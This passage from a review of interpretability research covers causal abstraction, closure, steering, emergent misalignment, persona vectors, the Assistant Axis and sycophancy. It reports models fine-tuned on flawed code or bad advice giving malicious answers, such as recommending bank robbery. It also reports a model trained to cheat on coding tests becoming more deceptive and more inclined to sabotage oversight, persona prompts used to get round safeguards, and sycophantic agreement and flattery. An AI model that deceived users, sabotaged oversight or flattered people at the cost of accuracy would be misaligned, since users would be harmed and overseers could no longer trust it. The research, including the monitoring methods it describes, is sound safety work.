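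The method can also help explain a behavioural difference. Geiger and colleagues compared two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". Both got over 99% of their training examples right, but on new examples a network based on the language model BERT got 88% right, while an LSTM, an older design, got 46%. The rules that generated the correct answers work phrase by phrase, and interchange interventions showed that the BERT network had partly learned this structure. They found no sign of it in the LSTM, a difference that the training scores did not reveal. The structure is a plausible reason for the BERT network's better performance, but two networks are too few to establish that it was the cause.

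Researchers can also use the test to train a network so that its internal structure matches that of a chosen simpler model, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes.

### Explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation's behavioural faithfulness from its explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. Its explanatory faithfulness, over a set of inputs, is how closely the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the network's activations at that layer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, its description had behavioural faithfulness, since that method gives 95, as the network did, but it lacked explanatory faithfulness because the network had used other steps.

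Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that how closely the two levels must match depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who needs a guarantee about a critical system will want a more precise account than someone who only wants to steer it. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that nobody can interpret a neural network as such, only at a given scale of precision.

An algorithm's intermediate value might be the number 9, while the network's activations at that point might be a list of 768 numbers. To compare them, someone has to supply a translation, called τ in causal abstraction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a network contains one idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation, and that researchers are trying to recover it. Two results from 2025 suggest that the usual tests can't single it out.

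### Sutter and colleagues: maps that do the work themselves

Most researchers allow only linear translations, in which each variable of the algorithm corresponds to fixed directions in the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without some restriction on the translation, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task.

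The proof needs five assumptions, which the researchers consider reasonable for most networks:

- One could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
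- The network solves the task.

The adding network shows roughly why the result holds. Every input produces its own pattern at L, so a complicated enough map can recover x, y and z from the pattern and compute x + y as S. If a researcher then sets S to 9 while z is 3, the map only has to convert these values into a pattern that makes the rest of the network output 12, and by assumption such a pattern exists. The network passes the test even though the map has done the addition. The same method would work for an algorithm that adds y and z first, or one that doubles x and later halves it.

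The researchers then tested whether they could find such maps in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm first works out whether the giver is the person named first or second, and then picks the other name. With non-linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for untrained models with random weights.

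The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map was almost perfectly accurate at every step, including the start. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and was close to perfect only in the fully trained model. If a method finds the algorithm equally well before and after the model has learned the task, we can't learn anything from it about what the model learned.

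A proof that a map exists doesn't guarantee that researchers can find it. A smaller task was to determine whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal. On random networks, non-linear maps reached over 80% for one algorithm but stayed around 50% for another that begins by copying the first item. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the maps they used were too small.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. The Pythia results seem to favour this, since the linear maps roughly tracked what the model could do. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument, and they cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

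Another reply is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. When the researchers fitted a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the accuracy was low. This test requires no guesses about how networks encode things, and people already hold behavioural accounts to the same standard. However, it depends on choosing the new inputs well, because the same kind of map had succeeded on new sentences when the names were familiar. Fitting the map to an untrained copy of the network would be an easy additional check. If the score is just as high there, it is not evidence about the trained network.

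### Méloux and colleagues: 45,702 explanations of one network

Simple maps don't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, a logical function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

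The network was small enough to search exhaustively, so the researchers listed every possible circuit and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each, they then looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. The labellings were about as simple as possible, since each one just divided a neuron's activations into values that count as 0 and values that count as 1.

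They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could correspond to each algorithm's variables. They found 159 mappings, some for each algorithm, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Across both directions, they found 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had only one explanation when they started with circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping when they started with algorithms. In a network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

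This is a clear case of underdetermination, but the numbers overstate the problem for language models. Some of the 85 circuits may be real duplicates, since networks often contain backups and this one could compute XOR in several places. Duplication doesn't explain why a single circuit can have hundreds of interpretations. A likelier reason is that XOR has only four possible inputs, so few tests could show an interpretation to be wrong. A network that adds three digits can be tested with a million swaps. The number of explanations also fell when the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, up to four, which is consistent with this reason. Nobody knows how far it would fall for a model that has to handle all kinds of text, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

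A pragmatist can accept many explanations of the same network, as long as each one predicts what the network does and helps people control it. That works until two explanations imply different actions, such as removing different neurons. Researchers should then try both, and the result will count against at least one explanation.

A stricter response is to require an explanation to account for all the network's activations and to show that any parts it leaves out make no difference. This would rule out many of the 85 circuits, since the researchers tested each one with the rest of the network removed. Preferring the simplest explanation is of limited help, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and an extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different account.

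The search for a single explanation may also be a mistake. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions. If no intervention could distinguish two explanations of a network, they may be the same explanation in different notation. McCracken and colleagues made a similar argument about the clock and the pizza.

Causal abstraction allows several different networks to share one simpler model, so a higher-level account can be true of all of them despite multiple realisation. But one network can also have several simpler models, which makes rival accounts harder to reconcile, because a perfect score for one doesn't rule out the others.

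### Closure

The adding network gives its answer and stops. A conversation or a society continues, so a summary of it has to keep working from one step to the next. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, study when this is possible. (This is Bernhard Geiger, an information theorist, and not the Geiger of the adding network.)

Let X be the full state of a system over time and Z a summary calculated from it. The summary has informational closure if

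I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that someone who has followed only the summary can predict its future as well as someone who has followed every detail.

One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. The full state specifies which chamber each molecule is in, and the summary is the number in the left chamber. Suppose there are 40 molecules, 30 of them on the left, and q is 0.5. The number on the left falls with probability 0.5 × 30/40 = 37.5% and rises with probability 0.5 × 10/40 = 12.5%. These probabilities are the same whichever 30 molecules are on the left, so the summary is closed.

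Now suppose that ten of the molecules are stuck. If all ten are on the left, only 20 of the molecules there can leave, and the chance of a fall drops to 25%. If all ten are on the right, the chance is still 37.5%. The count alone is therefore no longer enough to predict the chance of a fall. The average rate of false agreement failed as a summary of models A and B for much the same reason, because it left out which users received the false agreement.

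Closure also has a version for control. A summary has causal closure if someone who sets its value gains as much control over its future as they could by arranging the details. *Emergence* (2025), a review, gives the example of software: a programmer who edits the code reliably controls the computer without knowing the paths of individual electrons. Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, as long as X includes everything relevant. If it doesn't, closure is only a best guess about causes. (Even a full proof would leave open the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's worry that lower-level causes leave nothing for higher-level ones to do.)

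A third version, computational closure, is weaker. Its definition groups together all the histories of a system that lead to the same forecast. These groups are the states of a minimal machine that could generate the system's behaviour. One can build such a machine for the full system and another for the summary. The summary has computational closure if merging states of the first machine produces the second. As with causal abstraction, the result is then the same whether one summarises before or after building the machine. If a summary of the current state has informational closure, it also has computational closure, but the reverse doesn't hold.

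Closure can greatly reduce the computation a simulation needs. Rosas and colleagues describe simulations of refugees moving between places. If the chance of leaving depends only on the place, the number of people in each place is a closed summary under certain conditions. Researchers can then simulate those numbers exactly without tracking individuals, and the computation required depends mainly on the number of places. If families with children moved less often than other people, the totals would no longer be enough, and researchers would have to count those families separately.

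A closed summary can also be useless. If somebody tosses a coin throughout a conversation, the record of tosses is closed, since reading the transcript doesn't help to predict the next toss. Researchers therefore also need to show that a closed summary contains something people want to know.

### Testing a summary of a conversation

For a chatbot's disposition to give in to insistent users, a natural summary of a conversation would be how many times the user has insisted and whether the chatbot has given in yet. The test is whether this summary predicts the conversation's course as well as the full state does.

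The chatbot's full state is the text so far, including any hidden instructions. With fixed weights and settings, the text determines the activations and the probability of every possible reply. So a perfect predictor that had the weights and the text would learn nothing more from the activations. Examining the activations can still help researchers find a better summary, for example by revealing that the network responds to annoyance rather than the number of messages.

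Researchers could test the summary by collecting differently worded conversations in which the user has insisted five times and the chatbot has not yet given in. They would then have the chatbot write the next reply to each one 100 times. If the summary is closed, the chatbot should give in equally often in every conversation, apart from chance variation. In the medical study, the summary "described a severe headache" would have left out the sudden onset, which may have changed GPT-4o's advice.

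A single overall score can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot gives in to 10% of polite users and 30% of rude ones at this point, and that the groups are equally common. The summary, which doesn't record tone, predicts 20% for everybody. The uncertainty about the next reply is then 0.72 bits, and knowing the tone would reduce it by only about 0.05 bits. Judged by that figure, the summary looks almost complete, although rude users get a false answer three times as often. Reporting the forecasts separately for each kind of conversation would be better.

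Adding the user's tone could fix the summary, but the summary would then also have to predict the user's tone at the next turn, because a closed summary has to predict all of its own variables. Most behavioural explanations don't describe what the user does after reading the chatbot's reply, even if they predict that reply very well.

Testing the user's side is harder because researchers can't return a person to an earlier turn and try again. They would need to randomly assign many people, at a given turn, to receive one of two replies that the summary treats as the same, such as a refusal with an explanation and a refusal without one. If the two groups then insist, accept the answer or leave at different rates, the summary has left out something that affects how users respond. Records of ordinary conversations are weaker evidence because nobody assigned the replies at random. The data must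 also include the people who left.

A broader test would compare two prediction programs, one using only the summary and the other the whole transcript, on conversations that neither had seen. If the second reliably does better, the summary omits information that helps prediction, so it isn't closed. If they do equally well, the summary may be closed, or the second program may have failed to use what was in the transcript.

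### Applications beyond single networks

The interchange interventions described above all involve single networks that are small by current standards, but causal abstraction can also be applied to other systems. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the general theory, compares studying a modern network to studying the weather or an economy, and cites applications to weather patterns and human brains. Pîslar and colleagues add physical systems, batteries and epidemics. Rosas and colleagues apply closure to mathematical models, including the gas, magnets, random walks on networks and a simple model of memory. None of these examples is a conversation between a person and a chatbot, or a group of language models. At the interactive level, researchers can therefore use closure mostly to identify what they would need to show.

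The naming game comes closest to an application. In the simulation by Flint and colleagues, the number of agents with each possible memory is a closed summary, because agents choose based only on their memory and are paired at random, so it doesn't matter which agent holds which memory. The share of agents that last chose M is not a closed summary, because agents that chose M after two failures will behave differently from agents that have just matched on it.

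The summary probably works for real model agents too, since the simulated ones behaved much like them. But it works because the researchers gave the agents short memories and didn't let them choose their partners. People remember more than a few rounds and choose whom they talk to, so a summary of a human group, or of people mixed with chatbots, would have to include much more.

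## Studies that connect two levels

Causal abstraction and closure set a standard that researchers can rarely meet with a large language model. Those who want to connect two levels usually have the more modest aim of finding one variable at one level that produces one effect at another.

Studies that connect two levels first establish an effect, such as a chatbot giving in more often after a user has insisted for ten turns. They then propose a variable at the next level that should produce the effect, such as a feature that represents annoyance. Finally, they change that variable, keep everything else as constant as possible, and check whether the effect changes as predicted in cases they didn't use to find the variable.

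It helps to change the variable in both directions. If the annoyance feature makes the chatbot give in, adding it to a calm conversation should have the same effect, and removing it from a heated one should make the chatbot hold firm. It also helps to repeat the experiment with randomly chosen variables, because a large enough change almost anywhere in a network will affect its output. Researchers call it steering when they add a chosen pattern to the activations while the model writes. Steering can make the text much less coherent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the same trait. A steered chatbot may therefore stop giving in only because its replies no longer make sense.

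### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of this procedure began with unexpected behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code and answers that had security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

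They also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes. Neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code presented as educational had this effect. The flaws alone can't explain the effect, because the educational code had them too. An assistant that writes flawed code for a security class is doing what the user wants. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

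Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect isn't specific to code. They produced bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each. All the resulting models became broadly misaligned, while models trained on good advice did not. When they asked the model trained on bad car maintenance advice for ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

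Reinforcement learning also produced the effect, even though its only training signal, a score that rewarded bad answers, carries far less information than thousands of written examples. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. On their account, a model learns many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because such a character makes bad advice more probable, and this also brings out the character's other habits.

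This account names a variable inside the network, so they could look for it. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations, which gave them 2.1 million features, and then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment and recorded how much each feature's average activity had changed.
2. They ranked the features by the size of the increase and kept the top 1,000.
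3. They steered the original model with each of these, limited the strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment. They also subtracted these from the fine-tuned models.
4. They read the texts on which the ten features were most active, to find out what each one represented.

The most powerful feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

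A single evil character does not fully explain the results. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any one feature. Fine-tuning probably strengthens a mixture of features, and the mixture depends on the data.

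Wang and colleagues also reversed the effect. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model given health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code. So training can weaken the general character without weakening the narrow habit as much, as one would expect if fine-tuning on insecure code had taught the model the habit and strengthened the character separately.

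### The same test in four open models

The finding came from one company's model and autoencoder, so it needs checking elsewhere. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (August 2026) repeated the procedure on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, the models gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of test questions.

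From the features that had changed most, the researchers chose 126 whose descriptions sounded relevant, but only 25 of these produced coherent misalignment when used for steering. They also steered three of the models with 50 features each, drawn at random from the same pool of changed features. The best coherent result for a random feature averaged 0.2% misaligned answers or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for a chosen one. The descriptions therefore helped the researchers find features that had an effect.

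The strongest feature, in Gemma 3, produced 62% misaligned answers when turned up very high, well above the 35% that fine-tuning produced in the same model. This doesn't show how much of the 35% the feature was responsible for. Testing that requires removing the feature from the fine-tuned model, and the results of such removals were mixed. Removing some features reduced misalignment to about 1%. But removing the features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably eliminate it from the fine-tuned versions, which presumably could produce the same behaviour in another way.

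Vetter and colleagues also found no correlation between how much fine-tuning had changed a feature and how strongly the feature affected behaviour. A list of the biggest internal changes is a reasonable place to start looking, but its order is therefore a poor guide to which changes matter.

### Persona vectors and forecasts from inside the model

Searching through a large dictionary of features is useful when nobody knows what to look for. If researchers already have a trait in mind, there is a more direct method, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how it works. Researchers write one prompt that calls for the trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and another that calls for its opposite. The model answers a set of questions under each prompt. A second model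 scores the answers, and the researchers keep only those that are coherent and clearly show what the prompt asked for. They then average the activations for each group and subtract:

v = (average with the trait) − (average with its opposite)

The result, v, is the persona vector. Adding a multiple of v steers the model towards the trait, and how far the activations lie along v measures the trait. Chen and colleagues proposed using this measurement to monitor fine-tuning and filter training data. If training on a dataset moves a model along the vector for evil, the model should become more evil, and developers could detect this before users do.

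The accuracy of such forecasts depends on what is being predicted. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the change in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. They then mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero.

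This could be an early warning or a false alarm, since the model with 5% bad data passed the behavioural test. Results from another model in the study suggest that such alarms can be right. After being trained to cheat on coding problems, that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although its toxic persona feature was more active than before. On other tests, it was more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight than it had been before the training.

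Vetter and colleagues provide a counterexample. For each of 23 features that could cause misalignment, they found the 1,000 web documents, out of a million, on which it was most active. Many of these documents were about villains, domination or manipulation. Fine-tuning on them made 21 of the 23 features more active, as one would predict, but the models didn't become coherently misaligned. For three features, the researchers also turned such documents into questions and answers, keeping the human wording. After fine-tuning on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time, and about a third of its answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers on the same subjects for the fine-tuning, 10.4% of answers were misaligned and under a tenth were incoherent. With new questions and answers based on random documents, 4.0% were misaligned.

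So a shift in the expected direction is not enough to forecast misbehaviour. It also matters whether the training data presents the character as an assistant answering a user, or perhaps whether a model wrote the data. This experiment doesn't separate the two. A usable forecast would need a threshold, and figures for how often models above it behave well and models below it behave badly.

Persona vectors support the idea that the characters exist before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits from 17 checkpoints from the training of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of the initial training, and adding them to the finished chat model still brought out the traits. However, the early vectors differed considerably from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction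 and 0 means unrelated directions).

How strongly a vector steered the model also did not always match how reliably the model could show the trait. At some early stages, the model rarely acted out a trait when asked, yet the vector from those few successes steered it as strongly as later vectors did. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method fails to extract a vector for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model can make up for this, and that two traits can interfere when steered together. It leaves open whether a map of a model's traits still holds after fine-tuning, which matters if the map is to be used for monitoring.

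### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector describes a tendency of the model, but the same measurement can also follow a conversation turn by turn. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues did this in *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) with three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activations for each. The characters differed most in how much they resembled the usual helpful assistant. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activations when it behaves normally minus its average over the characters.

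Steering a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was prompted to act as an economist and asked about its origins, it normally named the company that made it, but with steering it said it was born in São Paulo.

Lu and colleagues studied how conversations change a model's position on this axis by having other language models play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models, whichever of three language models played the user.

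In Lu and colleagues' analysis, a reply's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just said, which is somewhat different from the gradual slide that their term "persona drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and answered unethical requests. After the user asked some ordinary how-to questions, it returned to the normal range, and it then refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport.

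If the latest message matters most, a long drift happens only if the user keeps sending the same kind of message. Whether users do this depends partly on the replies they get, and can't be determined from measurements inside the model.

The axis is also loosely related to behaviour. The researchers began 2,750 conversations by giving a model a role and an innocent question, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role itself still mattered, as the model complied more often as a demon than as an angel, although the two are about equally far from the assistant.

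To test whether the position on the axis causes harmful replies, Lu and colleagues stopped the models from moving too far along it. They call this activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v, which brings the position up to 5. Unlike ordinary steering, capping doesn't change the activations as long as the model stays in its normal range.

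With the best settings, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to get round the model's safeguards, and it did not lower performance on four standard benchmarks. The researchers chose these settings partly for their results on the same prompts, so the reduction on new prompts might be smaller.

The evidence that capping prevents harm in drifting conversations is weaker, because it consists of a few case studies. In one, a user becomes convinced that Qwen is awakening, and the model replies, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation with capping and got much more careful replies. But they reused the user's messages word for word, and a real user might have reacted differently to the new replies. The replay therefore shows that the capped model responds better to those messages, but it doesn't show whether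 the conversation would have gone better. The researchers say that a study with people is needed.

### A steering vector tested on people

One experiment has gone further by testing an internal change on real users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made a vector for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, claims to have feelings and interest in the user's life. They applied it to Llama 3.1 at five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

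In a smaller preliminary study, people's ratings of how relationship-seeking the model was rose roughly linearly with the vector's strength, so the internal change had a simple effect on behaviour. But how engaging people found the model and how attached they became peaked at a strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Someone who knew only that the vector made the model warmer would probably have predicted that a higher strength would produce more attachment.

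In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. People's sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and grew faster with the warm versions. About 23% of the participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. Developers usually collect preferences from one conversation per person, which would have shown the warm versions' initial appeal but not what happened over the following month.

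This is much stronger evidence about interaction than a simulated conversation, because each person was free to respond to what the model said. But the participants talked to the model when the researchers asked them to, and people who seek out a companion chatbot may react differently.

### Steering agents in social simulations

Researchers who use language models to simulate societies have the related problem that they can't identify the rules their agents follow. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (September 2026), Fan, Murugan and colleagues proposed solving this by finding the relevant variables inside the model and turning them up or down.

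In one test, agents based on Llama 3.3 chose between 50 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of winning n tokens. An agent that maximised its average payoff would switch to the gamble when n passed 100. The unsteered agents switched at about 125, so they were somewhat cautious, as people are. This caution was difficult to adjust with a prompt. Telling the agents to be "barely" risky had no effect, while telling them to be "slightly" risky made them gamble for a prize of 20 to 25 tokens. Steering with two features related to risk gave more gradual control and moved the switch to between about 65 and 75.

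Steering with a linear probe was the most precise. Fan and colleagues could put the switching point almost anywhere between 30 and 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2. But the low end of this range casts doubt on what they were steering. When n is 30, even winning the gamble yields less than the certain 50 tokens, so no attitude to risk could justify taking it. The agents must have been doing something else, such as favouring the option that the prompt called risky. The probe could easily have picked this up, because the researchers trained it to distinguish trials in which the agent gambled from those in which it didn't. The direction it found leads to the choice, but need not represent a taste for risk.

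A similar doubt applies to their ultimatum game, in which a proposer divides 100 tokens and the agent either accepts its share or leaves both with nothing. They count accepting a low offer as altruistic, but a completely selfish agent would accept it too, since a few tokens are better than none. They could distinguish altruism from selfishness by steering the same variable in a game where the agent decides how much of its own money to give away. Checks on new cases like this are needed because exact control in one game doesn't establish that the variable is correctly named.

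Steering was also not always better than prompting. In a creativity test that asked for uses of a brick, telling the model to reason step by step raised the average score by 1.52 points, while steering with creativity features lowered it by 0.23.

Fan and colleagues steered agents one at a time and leave groups to future work, so their study links a mechanism to the behaviour of a simulated person rather than to an interaction. The studies differ a good deal in who was on the other side:

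| Study | What the researchers changed inside the model | What they measured | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Persona features | Answers to set prompts | No users |
| Lu and colleagues | Position on the Assistant Axis | Replies to set prompts and in replayed conversations | Simulated users |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking vector | Engagement, attachment and health over a month | 3,534 adults in the UK |
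| Fan and colleagues | Features and probe directions for risk, altruism and creativity | Choices in games and lists of ideas | Single simulated agents |

Research on groups of agents has so far produced more plans than evidence. In *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) propose tracing collective failures to parts of the individual networks, for example by finding an attention head that copies harmful words from another agent's message, but they report no experiments. The naming game would be a good place to start, since researchers already know that most of the bias towards M comes from agents that have just failed twice. They could look for a feature that is active after two failures, suppress it in every agent and see whether populations still settle on M. If M lost its advantage, that would connect all three levels.

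### Layer attribution and its blind spot

All these studies begin with a guess about where a behaviour comes from. Zhang and colleagues' persistence rule, which they call layer attribution, is a general way to make that guess. They attribute patterns that persist to a foundational layer (the model's architecture, memory, attention and representations) and patterns that shift to a modulation layer (the model's role, goals and partners, and the rules people impose on it).

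Zhang and colleagues sensibly conclude that how well a model can substitute for people in a simulation depends on the question and on whether the layer that matters for that question works as it does in people. A model may reproduce individual biases quite well and still show too narrow a range of opinions when researchers use it to simulate a whole society. They argue for this framework but have not tested it in an experiment.

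The Assistant Axis is a case in which the rule misleads. Persona drift changes with the subject of conversation, so the rule would place its source in the modulation layer and suggest a remedy there, such as keeping the chatbot away from emotional subjects. Yet in the case studies, capping the activations also prevented the harmful replies, with the subject unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful replies were this common:

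| | Coding | Conversations with a distressed user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1% | 11% |
| Capped model | 1% | 3% |

Changing the subject alone lowers the 11% by 10 percentage points, and capping alone lowers it by 8. These reductions add up to 18 points, more than the original 11, so the 11% can't be divided into a share from the network and a share from the conversation. Most of it required both. Zhang and colleagues allow that a behaviour can come from an interaction between the layers, but watching whether the behaviour persists across settings won't reveal this. Researchers have to change the network and the setting separately and then together, as in the table.

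The rule can also mislead people about remedies. Zhang and colleagues say that foundational problems need deeper repair. Emergent misalignment looks foundational because it appears on many kinds of unrelated questions, and a change to the weights did cause it. Yet about 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all of it.

### Tools borrowed from neuroscience

He and colleagues instead ask which methods suit each of Marr's levels. For studying neural networks, they recommend the tools of neuroscientists, who have spent decades trying to relate brains to behaviour. For the computational level, these include psychophysics, in which researchers vary a stimulus in small steps and record when the response changes. The lottery with its rising prize is an experiment of this kind. For the algorithmic level, they suggest methods such as decoding, in which researchers try to read information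 from the activity of many neurons at once. For the implementation level, they suggest measuring and manipulating particular circuits.

They also point out that mapping every neuron and connection in a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, was not enough to explain how the worm behaves. They therefore want evidence from all three levels, and treat any inconsistency between levels as a reason to investigate further.

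Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a combination in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They asked whether language models use the same internal parts to work out what other people believe and to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In human brains, the areas for these two abilities overlap.

They first tested behaviour across 48 models and found a correlation of 0.68 between accuracy on tasks about beliefs and accuracy on tasks about indirect meaning. Some models could just be better at everything, so they also checked whether general language ability explained the result. A model's score on beliefs was the better predictor of its score on indirect meaning. This makes a shared mechanism more plausible, but two separate mechanisms could also improve together as models get larger and train on more text.

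To test whether reasoning about beliefs and understanding indirect meaning share a mechanism, the researchers borrowed functional localisation, a method that neuroscientists use with brain scanners. They gave the model stories that require reasoning about beliefs, such as one in which Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and closely matched stories that don't. The units whose activity differed most reliably between the two sets became candidates for the part of the network that handles beliefs. If the two abilities share a mechanism, interfering with these units should also damage the understanding of indirect meaning. Anyone with the weights can interfere with a model in this way as often as they like, which neuroscientists can rarely do with human volunteers.

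Tsvilodub and colleagues describe their combined evidence for a shared mechanism as suggestive. Their method also relies on an initial behavioural judgement about which stories require reasoning about beliefs, and they based their stories on materials that psychologists had developed for people. If a model can answer the question about Tom's keys by a shortcut that people don't use, the method will locate that shortcut instead.

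## One behaviour explained at all three levels: sycophancy

A chatbot is sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, like the chatbot that gives in about the Great Wall of China. Researchers have looked for the causes of sycophancy inside networks, measured how common it is in many models and tested its effects on several thousand people. They can also check their explanations against a real failure, because OpenAI had to withdraw an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 over sycophancy.

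Sycophancy covers at least three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, a model endorses a user's false claim, although it gives the right answer when nobody suggests a wrong one. In sycophantic praise, it compliments users more than they deserve. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions or self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", a test that counts agreement would miss the sycophancy, because the chatbot has contradicted the user.

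### False agreement and praise inside the network

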